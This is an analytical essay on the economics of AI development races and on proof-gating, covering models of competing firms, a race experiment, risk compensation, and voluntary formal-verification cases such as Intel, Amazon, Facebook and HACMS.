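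Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race in this model. With few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. If that carries over to gates, a subsidy for verification would be safest in a concentrated market, or if firms could spend it on nothing else. Voluntary action might also help, because in the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too.

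In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) identify two opposite ways that competition can distort the timing of releases. A first-mover advantage can bring products to market too early, especially when the firms' technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. A firm that plans to let someone else discover the problems could install a slow gate with little or no competitive disadvantage.

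### When rivals can respond

Firms that compete over many releases can make their restraint depend on their rival's. In a repeated version of the 10-point gate example, the two firms compete for a new prize with every release. Each installs the gate as long as the other does, and abandons it for good if it discovers that the other has skipped it. Each firm values a release at δ times the one before.

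A firm that keeps its gate earns 49 per release. If it skips the gate, it earns 54 once and 45 from then on. Keeping the gate is at least as good if

49 ≥ 54(1 − δ) + 45δ,

or δ ≥ 0.56. If the rival needs two releases to notice, the cheat earns 54 twice, and δ must be at least 0.75. If it needs three, δ must be at least 0.82. So a gate that would never survive a single contest can survive repeated ones, provided that the firms care about the future and find out quickly. A firm that is running out of money, or that expects the next release to settle the race, has a low δ.

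In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a much fuller version of this problem. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their technology, while the level society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. If the leading firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

The economists compare constant racing with "pacing", in which a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then waits. Only racing is stable at low levels of risk, either can be stable at intermediate levels, and only pacing is stable at high levels. The two-firm example is similar. With a 10-point gate that prevents four-fifths of disasters, neither firm gates if the ungated risk is below 20 per cent, and both gate if it is above about 24 per cent. Between those levels,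 each firm does what it expects the other to do.

Hidden work makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use systems internally before releasing them, so a rival sees new capabilities only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating more attractive.

This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge increased the danger. But their teams choose their safety level only once, so a team can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much safety to cut. When firms can respond to each other, they can also use knowledge to punish a rival that cheats. For proof-gating, the effect could depend on what a firm learns. A firm has a reason to drop its gate if it learns that a competitor's assistant is nearly as good as its own, but a reason to keep it if it has reliable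 news that the competitor still uses a gate.

Racing firms' interests sometimes conflict less than they seem to. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes him and models firms with such preferences. When the risk is high, each firm in the model wants to stop developing if and only if its rival stops. The firms therefore need to coordinate, but neither is tempted to continue if the other stops.

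The race can still continue until disaster strikes if each firm learns only slowly that the other has stopped. Faster detection generally helps, but it also tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Distrust has a similar effect, and neither firm stops if both think it likely enough that the other never will. In this model a firm that stops can never restart, but a firm can switch a gate on and off, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is probably the better guide to gating.

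### How people play a race

Real managers do not solve for equilibria. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once:

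| Choices in a round | First player earns | Second player earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
| First Unsafe, second Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game.

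A small risk could greatly increase a player's expected earnings. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60 per cent, a player who matched a consistently Safe rival would tie and earn 59 units. Choosing Unsafe once would win the race outright, with a setback risk of 6.7 per cent, and raise expected earnings to 103 units. If both players chose Unsafe throughout, however, each could expect only 27.

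Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected players' attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent version and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent version.

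The researchers later added the version with a 10 per cent maximum, in which the figure was 64.0 per cent. The difference from the other two versions was barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after adjusting for the players' characteristics. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. This is weak evidence about how people respond to danger.

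The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high, equivalent to a rise from 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. A separate analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, gave a weaker association that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

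The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). After other combinations of moves, the estimated effect of falling behind was close to zero or in the opposite direction.

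Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who used four simple strategies and tended to copy whichever earned more. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only stable strategy was to start Safe and then repeat the opponent's last move. At 60 per cent, starting with Unsafe did better. Together with the experiment, this suggests that if one vendor drops its gate, others could follow, but that a high enough risk to the vendors themselves would favour a cautious start.

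The experiment cannot show that competition makes people reckless, because every player had a rival. The players' choices also didn't endanger anyone outside the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same race with language models playing the companies, and extends it to more than two players. According to its full title, the models adopted extreme policies and varied less than people did, so it is doubtful that they can stand in for human managers.

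### Motives other than usefulness

In the two-firm example, a developer gains safety by accepting a lower chance of winning. The safety-usefulness trade-off model extends this idea to any loss of usefulness. It assumes that a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, and that it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for each unit lost. Anyone who wants more safety can then either invent measures that sacrifice less usefulness or get the developer to accept a greater loss, for example by persuading managers that the danger is greater than they thought. Valued employees can also do the latter by threatening to leave.

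A hypothetical developer will give up at most 3 percentage points of its chance of winning. A gate would lower that chance by 3 points and the risk of disaster by 8. A panel of human reviewers would lower the chance of winning by 1 point and the risk of disaster by half a point. Using both would exceed the developer's limit, so the model predicts that it will choose the gate.

The developer may choose the panel anyway. If the pressure comes from a government, a large customer or the public, the developer has to satisfy them, and they may have asked for human review because they understand it. Cost is then only one influence on the decision, and the developer may choose a measure that is easier to explain over one that offers excellent safety for the price.

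The same pressure can lead a developer to install a gate for the wrong reason. A customer who insists on "mathematically proved" software may not know what has been proved. An empty list of warnings satisfied the hospital's first specification, yet a gate using that specification would issue valid certificates. A developer with no real interest in safety could meet the customer's demand with such a gate and have almost no outputs refused.

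A developer's motives also affect how much of its chance of winning it will give up in order to gate. A firm that cared only about its expected share of the prize would gate alone if doing so lowered its chance of winning by up to 4.1 points. A firm that cared only about preventing a disaster would gate alone even if its chance of winning fell almost to zero, because the overall risk would still be no higher than the 10 per cent it would face if neither firm gated.

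But that conclusion depends on both firms being equally dangerous without a gate, and many developers believe they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a careful firm's product carries a 3 per cent risk without a gate and a 1 per cent risk with one, while its ungated rival's carries 10 per cent. If the firms are equally likely to win without the gate, the overall risk is 6.5 per cent. If the gate lowers the careful firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the overall risk falls only to 6.4 per cent. If it lowers that chance by more than about 11 points, the overall risk rises, because the more dangerous firm wins more often. A developer could therefore refuse a gate for the sake of safety. This argument depends on the developer correctly judging which firm is more careful, and its rival may be making the same argument.

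## Whether cheaper safety makes a race safer

If gates became cheap enough for every firm to install one, each firm's product would be safer as long as the firm kept working at the same speed. But the firm might speed up. Taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step safer is called risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of the benefit. So the number of firms that adopt proof-gating isn't enough to determine how far the risk of disaster falls.

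### How a safety advance turns into speed

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of this effect. Modeling Cooperation, which built the interactive version with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical case. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values, and every company and government learns of it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as dangerous as before.

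In the model, a curve shows the highest performance a firm can reach at each level of safety. A safety advance shifts the curve, so the firm can have the same performance with less risk or more performance at the same risk. A firm that wants to beat its rivals may prefer more performance.

Modeling Cooperation compares this with seat belts and bicycle helmets, where riskier behaviour usually offsets only part of the benefit. The group expects it to offset more of the benefit in AI because companies compete, outsiders bear some of the harm, and regulation is lacking.

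Competition isn't essential, though. Suppose a firm with no rivals has an existing business worth 10 units and is choosing how capable an AI to release. A capability of *C* adds *C* units to the firm's value, but with probability *C*/*S* it causes a disaster that leaves the firm with nothing, where *S* is the quality of the available safety methods. The firm maximises its expected value, (*C* + 10)(1 − *C*/*S*), by choosing *C* = (*S* − 10)/2, unless that exceeds 15, the most that anyone can build.

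| Quality of safety methods | Capability chosen | Risk at the original capability | Risk the firm takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 40 | 15 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 15 | 5% | 15% |

The first improvement makes a disaster more likely. When safety methods were poor, the firm released a weak product to protect its existing business. Better methods make a much stronger product worth the risk. The second improvement lowers the risk, because the firm's product is already as strong as the technology allows.

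Trager and colleagues' model has a similar limit, which Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary. At the boundary, more performance is prohibitively expensive, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety are likely to be there already. More careful companies have held back some performance, and a small safety improvement may only encourage them to add it. For these companies, only the largest improvements are sure to reduce risk.

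Total risk can also rise in Trager and colleagues' model, as it did in the table's second row, but only if the advance works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Losing part of the benefit is a more realistic concern.

### Cheaper computing and cheaper proofs

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make the trade-off more precise. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). These amounts determine its performance *p* and safety *s*:

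*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds that the firm avoids a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the firm's safety and performance work is. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more computing. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times the computing to double its performance.

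The remaining symbol, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the firm spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect safety, and if θ is negative, raising performance improves safety.

A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a firm with a performance of 3 beats a rival with 1 three times out of four. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. Every firm loses *d* if there is a disaster, and each also pays for its computing.

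For identical firms, cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. To see why, suppose that computing becomes cheaper and a firm buys *c* times as much for both purposes. Its odds of safety change by a factor of

*c*^(α − θβ).

If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, four times the computing halves the odds of safety, because the extra performance lowers the odds more than the extra safety work raises them. If θ is 0.5 instead, the odds rise by about 41 per cent. Jensen and colleagues checked the claim by solving the model numerically for many parameter values but did not prove it. They also offer no estimate of θ for real systems, so the result shows what to measure but does not predict whether cheaper chips will make a race safer.

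Subsidising one firm's computing can also reduce safety. A small discount may lead its rival to cut corners to keep up, though a very large one makes the favoured firm so dominant that it can be careful without losing its lead. Helping the firm that takes safety more seriously is not always right either, because the rival's response may outweigh the favoured firm's extra care. Jensen's *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, concludes that discounts for firms that pass a safety audit would probably do much more good than general price changes. By that reasoning, a government that wanted more gating should pay for accepted proofs of useful specifications rather than for computing that a firm could use for a faster model.

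Jensen and colleagues do not discuss proof-gating, so fitting a gate into their equations is a matter of interpretation. Proofs that need less computing would most naturally raise *A*, because the same computing produces more safety. A gate that refuses fewer useful outputs would lower θ, because the firm gives up less performance for the same safety.

In an illustrative case, two identical firms can each cause a disaster, which would cost each firm as much as the prize is worth. α, β and θ are all 0.5, *B* is 1, *A* starts at about 6, and a unit of computing costs a hundredth of the prize. Solving the equations gives a 19 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling *A* would cut the risk to 10.2 per cent if the firms kept their spending the same. But each firm responds by spending 30 per cent less on safety and 24 per cent more on performance, so the risk falls only to 12.6 per cent, and just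 over a quarter of the improvement is lost. If θ is halved instead of *A* being doubled, the risk falls from 19 to 16.6 per cent.

θ probably varies a great deal from one gate to another. The payment module's check stays equally simple however clever the agent is, so θ is close to zero for that harm. A proof that a whole program does what its users need gets harder as the AI writes larger and more intricate programs. There θ could be high, and cheaper computing could make matters worse even though the proof search runs on the same chips.

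### Three laboratories in Gan's model

Gan builds a numerical model of a race among three laboratories. The race begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing in fixed shares among customers, safety research and capability research. The danger of catastrophe rises with an AI's capability and with the speed of progress. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger, and a year of research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at any later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. A catastrophe at one laboratory ruins all three.

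Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

Gan derives how much good a month's delay must do before a laboratory will accept it. Let *N* be the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates and π the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added together) by at least *r*. A racing laboratory bears only one *N*th of the hazard that its own research adds, and delay also lowers its chance of the prize. It therefore demands a reduction of

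*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
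| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that racing laboratories would choose to spend 50 per cent. The other rows show what follows if that scenario is right. The common rule in the last row almost stops capability research. It maximises the laboratories' expected gains without counting what customers lose by waiting.

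The results depend heavily on the scenario. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the laboratories choose the assumed speed. Slowing down helps only because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime; otherwise, a slower laboratory would be exposed to danger for longer.

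The contest for the prize and the divided hazard reinforce each other, so the share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each laboratory count all the hazard it adds closes only 39 per cent. Adding competitors raises both spending on capability research and risk. Two laboratories spend 11 per cent of their computing on capability research and face a 53 per cent risk, while four spend the maximum of 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent risk.

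Gan then raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing, with no limit on speed. The laboratories increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the maximum possible, using computing that had served their customers. The risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Interpolation from Gan's other figures gives a risk of about 46 per cent if the laboratories had not increased capability research. With the same safety share and a common speed limit, the risk is 4.1 per cent.

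More productive safety research, which is the closest thing in this model to cheaper proofs, has a similar effect.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old pace | Capability research after speeding up | Risk after speeding up | Share of the gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
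| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

Racing offsets only a quarter to a third of the improvement. Laboratories under a common rule also speed up when safety research improves, but only slightly, so their risk still falls, from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent with the 1.25-fold improvement.

If one laboratory alone cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the same limit would bring if it bound all three. A milder limit of 10 per cent lowers the risk to 68 per cent if one laboratory adopts it and to 52 per cent if all three do. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps, a little restraint by one laboratory makes the others go faster.

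Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Sharing provers and specifications would not have this effect, because the laboratories would still compete on capability.

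Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Because the accord lets each laboratory choose its speed, it does not slow the race in the model. Its audits might increase safety effort, but even a fivefold increase in the safety share leaves the 53.6 per cent risk given above. The model doesn't include the audits, so it offers no evidence on how well they would work. Like the accord, a law that required gates but didn't limit speed would let each laboratory choose its speed, though the law would bind everyone.

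### A case where faster safety progress slows the race

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses its pace once. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other and reach the more hopeful conclusion that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

Let *g* be the speed at which the safe level of capability rises, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *b*. In the simplest version, disasters occur at a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is above the safe level. Lasting restraint is impossible if λ is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), and constant racing is unstable if λ is above (1 − *g*)*a*. Between the two limits, either can happen.

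With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and λ = 0.4, the firms race if *g* is 0.5, because λ is below the lower limit of 0.5. At *g* = 0.7 the limits are 0.3 and 0.6, so the firms might race or pace. At *g* = 0.85 λ is above the upper limit of 0.3, so racing is no longer stable. A firm that paces itself still advances at speed *g*, so it gives up less by waiting for safety when safety improves faster.

But a safety measure could instead reduce λ, the danger of going beyond the safe level, and that encourages racing. At *g* = 0.7, cutting λ from 0.7 to 0.2 moves the firms from a case where racing is unstable to one where lasting restraint is impossible. So a gate's effect on racing depends on which of the two it does. Proof methods that keep up with each new generation of AI would raise the safe level faster, while a gate that only limits the damage from a system nobody understands would mainly make racing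 ahead less dangerous.

### Where a gate differs from the models

In these models, firms can trade safety for performance a little at a time. A gate works differently for the harms its specification covers. The payment module keeps spending within 2,000 euros however capable the agent becomes and however hastily the firm trained it. As long as the firm leaves the module and its limit alone, it can't give up any of that protection to move faster, so the models probably overestimate risk compensation for covered harms.

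The firm can still compensate through harms that the gate does not cover. Reassured by the spending limit, it might give the agent access to customer records, or run many more copies of it. Let *c* be the share of an agent's expected harm that the gate prevents, and suppose that the remaining harm grows in proportion to use. Total harm returns to its old level once the firm uses the agent

1/(1 − *c*)

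times as much. If the gate prevents 80 per cent of the harm, the firm can use the agent five times as much before it loses the whole benefit. If it prevents 20 per cent, a 25 per cent increase is enough. A narrow specification is therefore easy to undo, and an AI agent is much easier to duplicate than a human employee.

More harm in total can be an acceptable outcome. Airliners are far safer per flight than the first aeroplanes, and although more people die in crashes than in 1905 because so many more fly, few would want to go back. The same reasoning applies to mistaken payments, which a bank can refund, but not to an irreversible catastrophe, which should be judged by its total probability.

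Heavier use can also weaken the protection against covered harms, because the proof depends on a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of a modelling error is one in a thousand at each step, doubling the number of steps from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the guaranteed probability of safety from 37 per cent to about 14. The firm can also rewrite the specification, for example by raising the spending limit to 10,000 euros because the gate has worked so well. Safety then becomes a matter of degree after all, even though the gate still issues valid certificates.

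How much a firm compensates for added safety by taking more risk depends on why it installed the gate. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is a poor guide to developers who act mainly to satisfy others. A firm that gates only because a customer insists may never have held back for fear of the harm. If so, it has no restraint to relax and might keep more of the safety benefit than a careful firm would, provided the customer asked for a specification worth proving.

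Gan's percentages are the hardest to apply to proof-gating. The catastrophe in that model is a loss of control over an AI, which could happen inside a laboratory before any product reached a gate. Slower capability research reduces the danger in the model, but a gate on customers' payments or prescriptions doesn't slow that research. A gate on the code that AI agents write for the laboratory's own experiments would slow it, at least while proofs remained expensive. Cheaper proofs would make laboratories more willing to install such a gate, but they would also remove most of the delay.

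## What firms have paid for without being required to

Some competing firms have paid for machine-checked proofs that they were free to skip, so proof-gating does not depend on law. They usually paid for proofs of a narrow property in a product that they sold or used on a huge scale.

### Intel after the division bug

In 1994 a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave slightly wrong answers to divisions. Intel claimed the error would occur only once every 27,000 years, but IBM estimated once every 24 days and stopped selling Pentiums (Tom's Hardware, *30 year old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*). After weeks of criticism and mockery, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million (Shirriff, 2024, *Intel's $475 million error*).

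The Pentium divided numbers by a version of long division. Let *d* be the divisor and *r* the remainder so far. At each step the chip looked up the next digit of the answer, *q*, in a table, and calculated

new remainder = 4*r* − *qd*,

where *q* is a whole number from −2 to 2. The method works only if the remainder always stays between −⅔*d* and ⅔*d*. Suppose *r* has reached the upper limit. Then 4*r* is 2⅔*d*, and the correct digit, 2, brings the remainder back to ⅔*d*. But five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2. With a 0, the remainder stays at 2⅔*d*, and no later digit is large enough to bring it back within the limits.

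Few divisions reach those five entries, so testing could easily miss them. A proof that every step keeps the remainder within its limits covers all possible divisions.

Such a proof would have caught the bug only if it proved the right statement. Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving out the five entries. Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and concluded that a mathematical mistake in the table's definition had left out 16 entries, only five of which cause errors. If he is right, a proof that the chip matched its own table definition would have succeeded, and Intel would still have shipped the bug.

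Intel turned to specialists in mathematical verification in the late 1990s, according to MacRumors' *Intel Not Taking Any Chances with Core i7* (2008), a summary of a New York Times report. At first, proofs only supplemented testing. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* that for the Core i7, launched in 2008, Intel made proofs the main way of validating the part of the chip that executes its basic operations, and dropped coverage-driven testing for that part. Coverage-driven testing tries to exercise every important situation. Eleven Intel engineers wrote the paper. A team several times that size would still have been a small expense for a company that spent over $500 million a year on testing, according to MacRumors.

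The potential loss had also grown. *Chips with Confidence* (2016), a set of slides about formal methods at Intel, cites a 2003 estimate that a similar bug could by then have cost $12 billion, about 25 times as much as the original, because Intel was selling many more chips.

AMD, Intel's main rival, worked with outside logicians in the 1990s to prove the division algorithm of its K5 processor correct. So the practice spread without a law requiring it in the processor market, where long design times allow time for slow proof searches.

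### Amazon and Facebook

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that engineers at the company have used formal specification and model checking on difficult designs since 2011. A model checker explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach and flags any that breaks a stated rule. Checking a model gives a weaker guarantee than a proof about the finished code, because the code may not match the model.

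Amazon's size makes rare errors expensive. If a service handles a million requests a second, a one-in-a-million coincidence happens about once a second. A start-up with ten requests a second would see it about once a day and could probably repair the damage by hand.

By 2019 Amazon was also applying automated reasoning to its cryptography, its storage and the virtualisation software that separates customers sharing a machine, according to FM@Scale's *Formal Methods at Scale* (2019). Every customer depends on these components, so one proof protects all of them. A leak between customers would also damage Amazon's business, since companies put their data on its machines only if they trust it to keep others out.

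The cost of all this work is hard to establish, and Amazon's engineers claim that some of it pays for itself. Antithesis' *Scaling Correctness*, a page for a podcast with the AWS engineer Marc Brooker, reports his view that early investment in correctness leads to faster delivery. That is plausible when the early work catches a design error that would take months to undo after launch. But neither source is independent, since Brooker had worked for years on the programme he was describing and Antithesis sells software testing.

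Amazon also sells formal checks of chatbot answers to other businesses, through a service called Automated Reasoning checks. Customers pay for each validation, which suggests that some businesses value the checks enough to buy them. The service leaves it to customers to block answers that fail, so those who buy the checks have not necessarily installed a gate.

Facebook installed something closer to a proof gate. Whenever a developer submits a change, Facebook runs Infer, a program that analyses code for errors, and the developer must deal with any problems it finds before the change goes in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that Infer took four hours to analyse all of Facebook's mobile code but less than ten minutes for a single change. To achieve that speed, Infer checked only for attempts to use data that does not exist and failures to release resources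 such as memory.

Facebook's case is the best evidence that a firm in a fast-moving market will accept a gate voluntarily. The gate was automatic, took minutes and needed no new specification for each change. Proving that a new feature did what users wanted would have had none of these advantages.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that holds and transfers digital money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Usually anyone can send it instructions and nobody can reverse a payment, so a bug can cost its users all their money within minutes.

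Suppose a contract holds 1,000 units for its depositors, and an attacker has deposited 10 of them. When a depositor requests a withdrawal, the contract checks the recorded balance, sends the money and then sets the balance to zero. On some blockchains, receiving money can start the recipient's own program. The attacker's program immediately requests another withdrawal. The contract has not yet set the balance to zero, so it still records 10 and pays again. After 100 withdrawals the contract is empty.

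A short property rules this out: whenever an outside program can run, the contract must hold at least as much money as it owes. In the faulty version, the contract holds 990 units after the first payment but its records show it owes 1,000, so the proof fails. If the programmer moves the last step to before the payment, the contract both holds and owes 990 when the attacker's program starts.

In 2016 an attacker used a flaw of this kind to take about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger to return the investors' money, but they could hardly do that after every theft.

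Specialist companies, including the one that employs Serbanuta and colleagues, now verify blockchain software, but many projects still rely on human code review and rewards for reporting bugs.

Part of the reason is that the developers may lose much less than their users. If a contract holds $100 million and has a 1 per cent chance of being emptied, a proof that removed this risk would be worth $1 million to the depositors. It would be worth only $50,000 to developers who expect to earn $5 million in future fees. They would refuse to pay $200,000 for it unless depositors were willing to leave for a verified rival.

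A lending contract carefully proven to meet its specification can still pay out far too much if somebody manipulates the outside source it relies on for prices. The weak point is the world model, as with the hospital's drug table.

### HACMS: a public investment in proof

DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for a much harder test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which set out to build vehicles that attackers could not take over remotely. The researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

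DARPA first gave professional attackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and their source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. For example, they could cut off the quadcopter's operator mid-flight and take control.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code in 16 months. They proved, among other properties, that it would ignore any malformed message or message from an unauthorised sender. The attackers had another six weeks but could not break in.

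In the next, tougher test, the researchers divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, kept apart by the seL4 kernel. One partition contained the verified software and the other an unverified camera application. The researchers gave the attackers full control of the camera's partition. The attackers destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not affect the flight controls. Boeing configured the helicopter's software in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

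These results are strong evidence that proofs can protect a real machine that also runs unverified software. But the programme assumed the hardware worked correctly and excluded physical attacks from the tests. Six weeks is also less time than a hostile government could spend on an attack.

Civilian use came more slowly. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would start to demand proofs in their contracts, and that suppliers would then use their new skills on insulin pumps and pacemakers. By 2017 the programme had studied applying its tools to ground robots, transport vehicles, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. These were all military projects, and only some of the studies included a working demonstration.

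The two components closest to commercial use, seL4 and the CompCert compiler, existed before HACMS began. CompCert was on sale, and work was under way to qualify it for aviation, where software already has to pass expensive certification. A proof could replace some of that certification work, but for a maker of cheap consumer drones it would be an extra cost.

HACMS therefore supports a modest version of the claim that proof-gating needs a mandate. Public money paid for the technology, but a successful demonstration did not create a large civilian market for it within a few years. The plan for reaching that market also relied on a requirement, set by a large customer rather than by a general law.

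### What the voluntary cases have in common

| Case | Who would bear the loss | Repair after release | Property checked | Reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | Intel, once it agreed to replace chips | Replace the chip | Correct arithmetic | Every chip sold |
| Amazon | Customers first, then Amazon | Possible for bugs, not for leaked data | Rules for core services | Every customer |
| Facebook | Users and Facebook | Software update | Two kinds of coding error | Every code change |
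| Smart contracts | Mostly depositors | Usually impossible | Money held covers money owed | Similar contracts |

A simple calculation shows how these conditions work together. Let *H* be the harm from an error, *b* the share of it that falls on the firm, Δ the amount by which a proof lowers the chance of that error in each product, and *n* the number of products that can use the same proof. If the proof costs *P*, it pays for itself when

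*n* · Δ · *b* · *H* > *P*.

Suppose a medical-software vendor's mistake would do $50 million of harm, of which the vendor would bear 10 per cent. A proof that lowers the chance of the mistake by one percentage point is worth $50,000 to the vendor. If the proof costs $200,000, the vendor will not buy it. The vendor would buy it if it bore all the harm, which would make the proof worth $500,000, if it could use the same proof in five products, or if AI cut the price to $40,000.

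*P* stays low when the property to be proved is narrow, and *H* is high when an error can't be reversed. Facebook's case shows that a very low *P* can make up for a modest *H*, which supports the idea that cheap proofs could spread without a law requiring them.

If the proof delays the product, the firm also has to add the value of the sales it loses to faster rivals, which the formula leaves out. Fisher and colleagues thought in 2017 that some sectors, such as online entertainment, would always find full proofs too expensive unless regulation, liability or insurers required them. Because of AI provers, "always" now looks too strong, at least for small programs, but proofs still cause delays and require specification work.

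These cases also make voluntary adoption look more common than it is, because companies publish papers about the proofs they completed but rarely about those they considered and rejected.

### How liability and insurance could help

Fisher and colleagues point out that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. They argue that doing so in certain industries might make verification a very good investment. Liability raises *b* in the vendor's calculation.

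Under the usual fault-based rule, a company pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. By this test, the vendor is careless if it skips the $200,000 proof, because the proof prevents an expected $500,000 of harm. The vendor could therefore owe compensation even though no statute mentions proofs.

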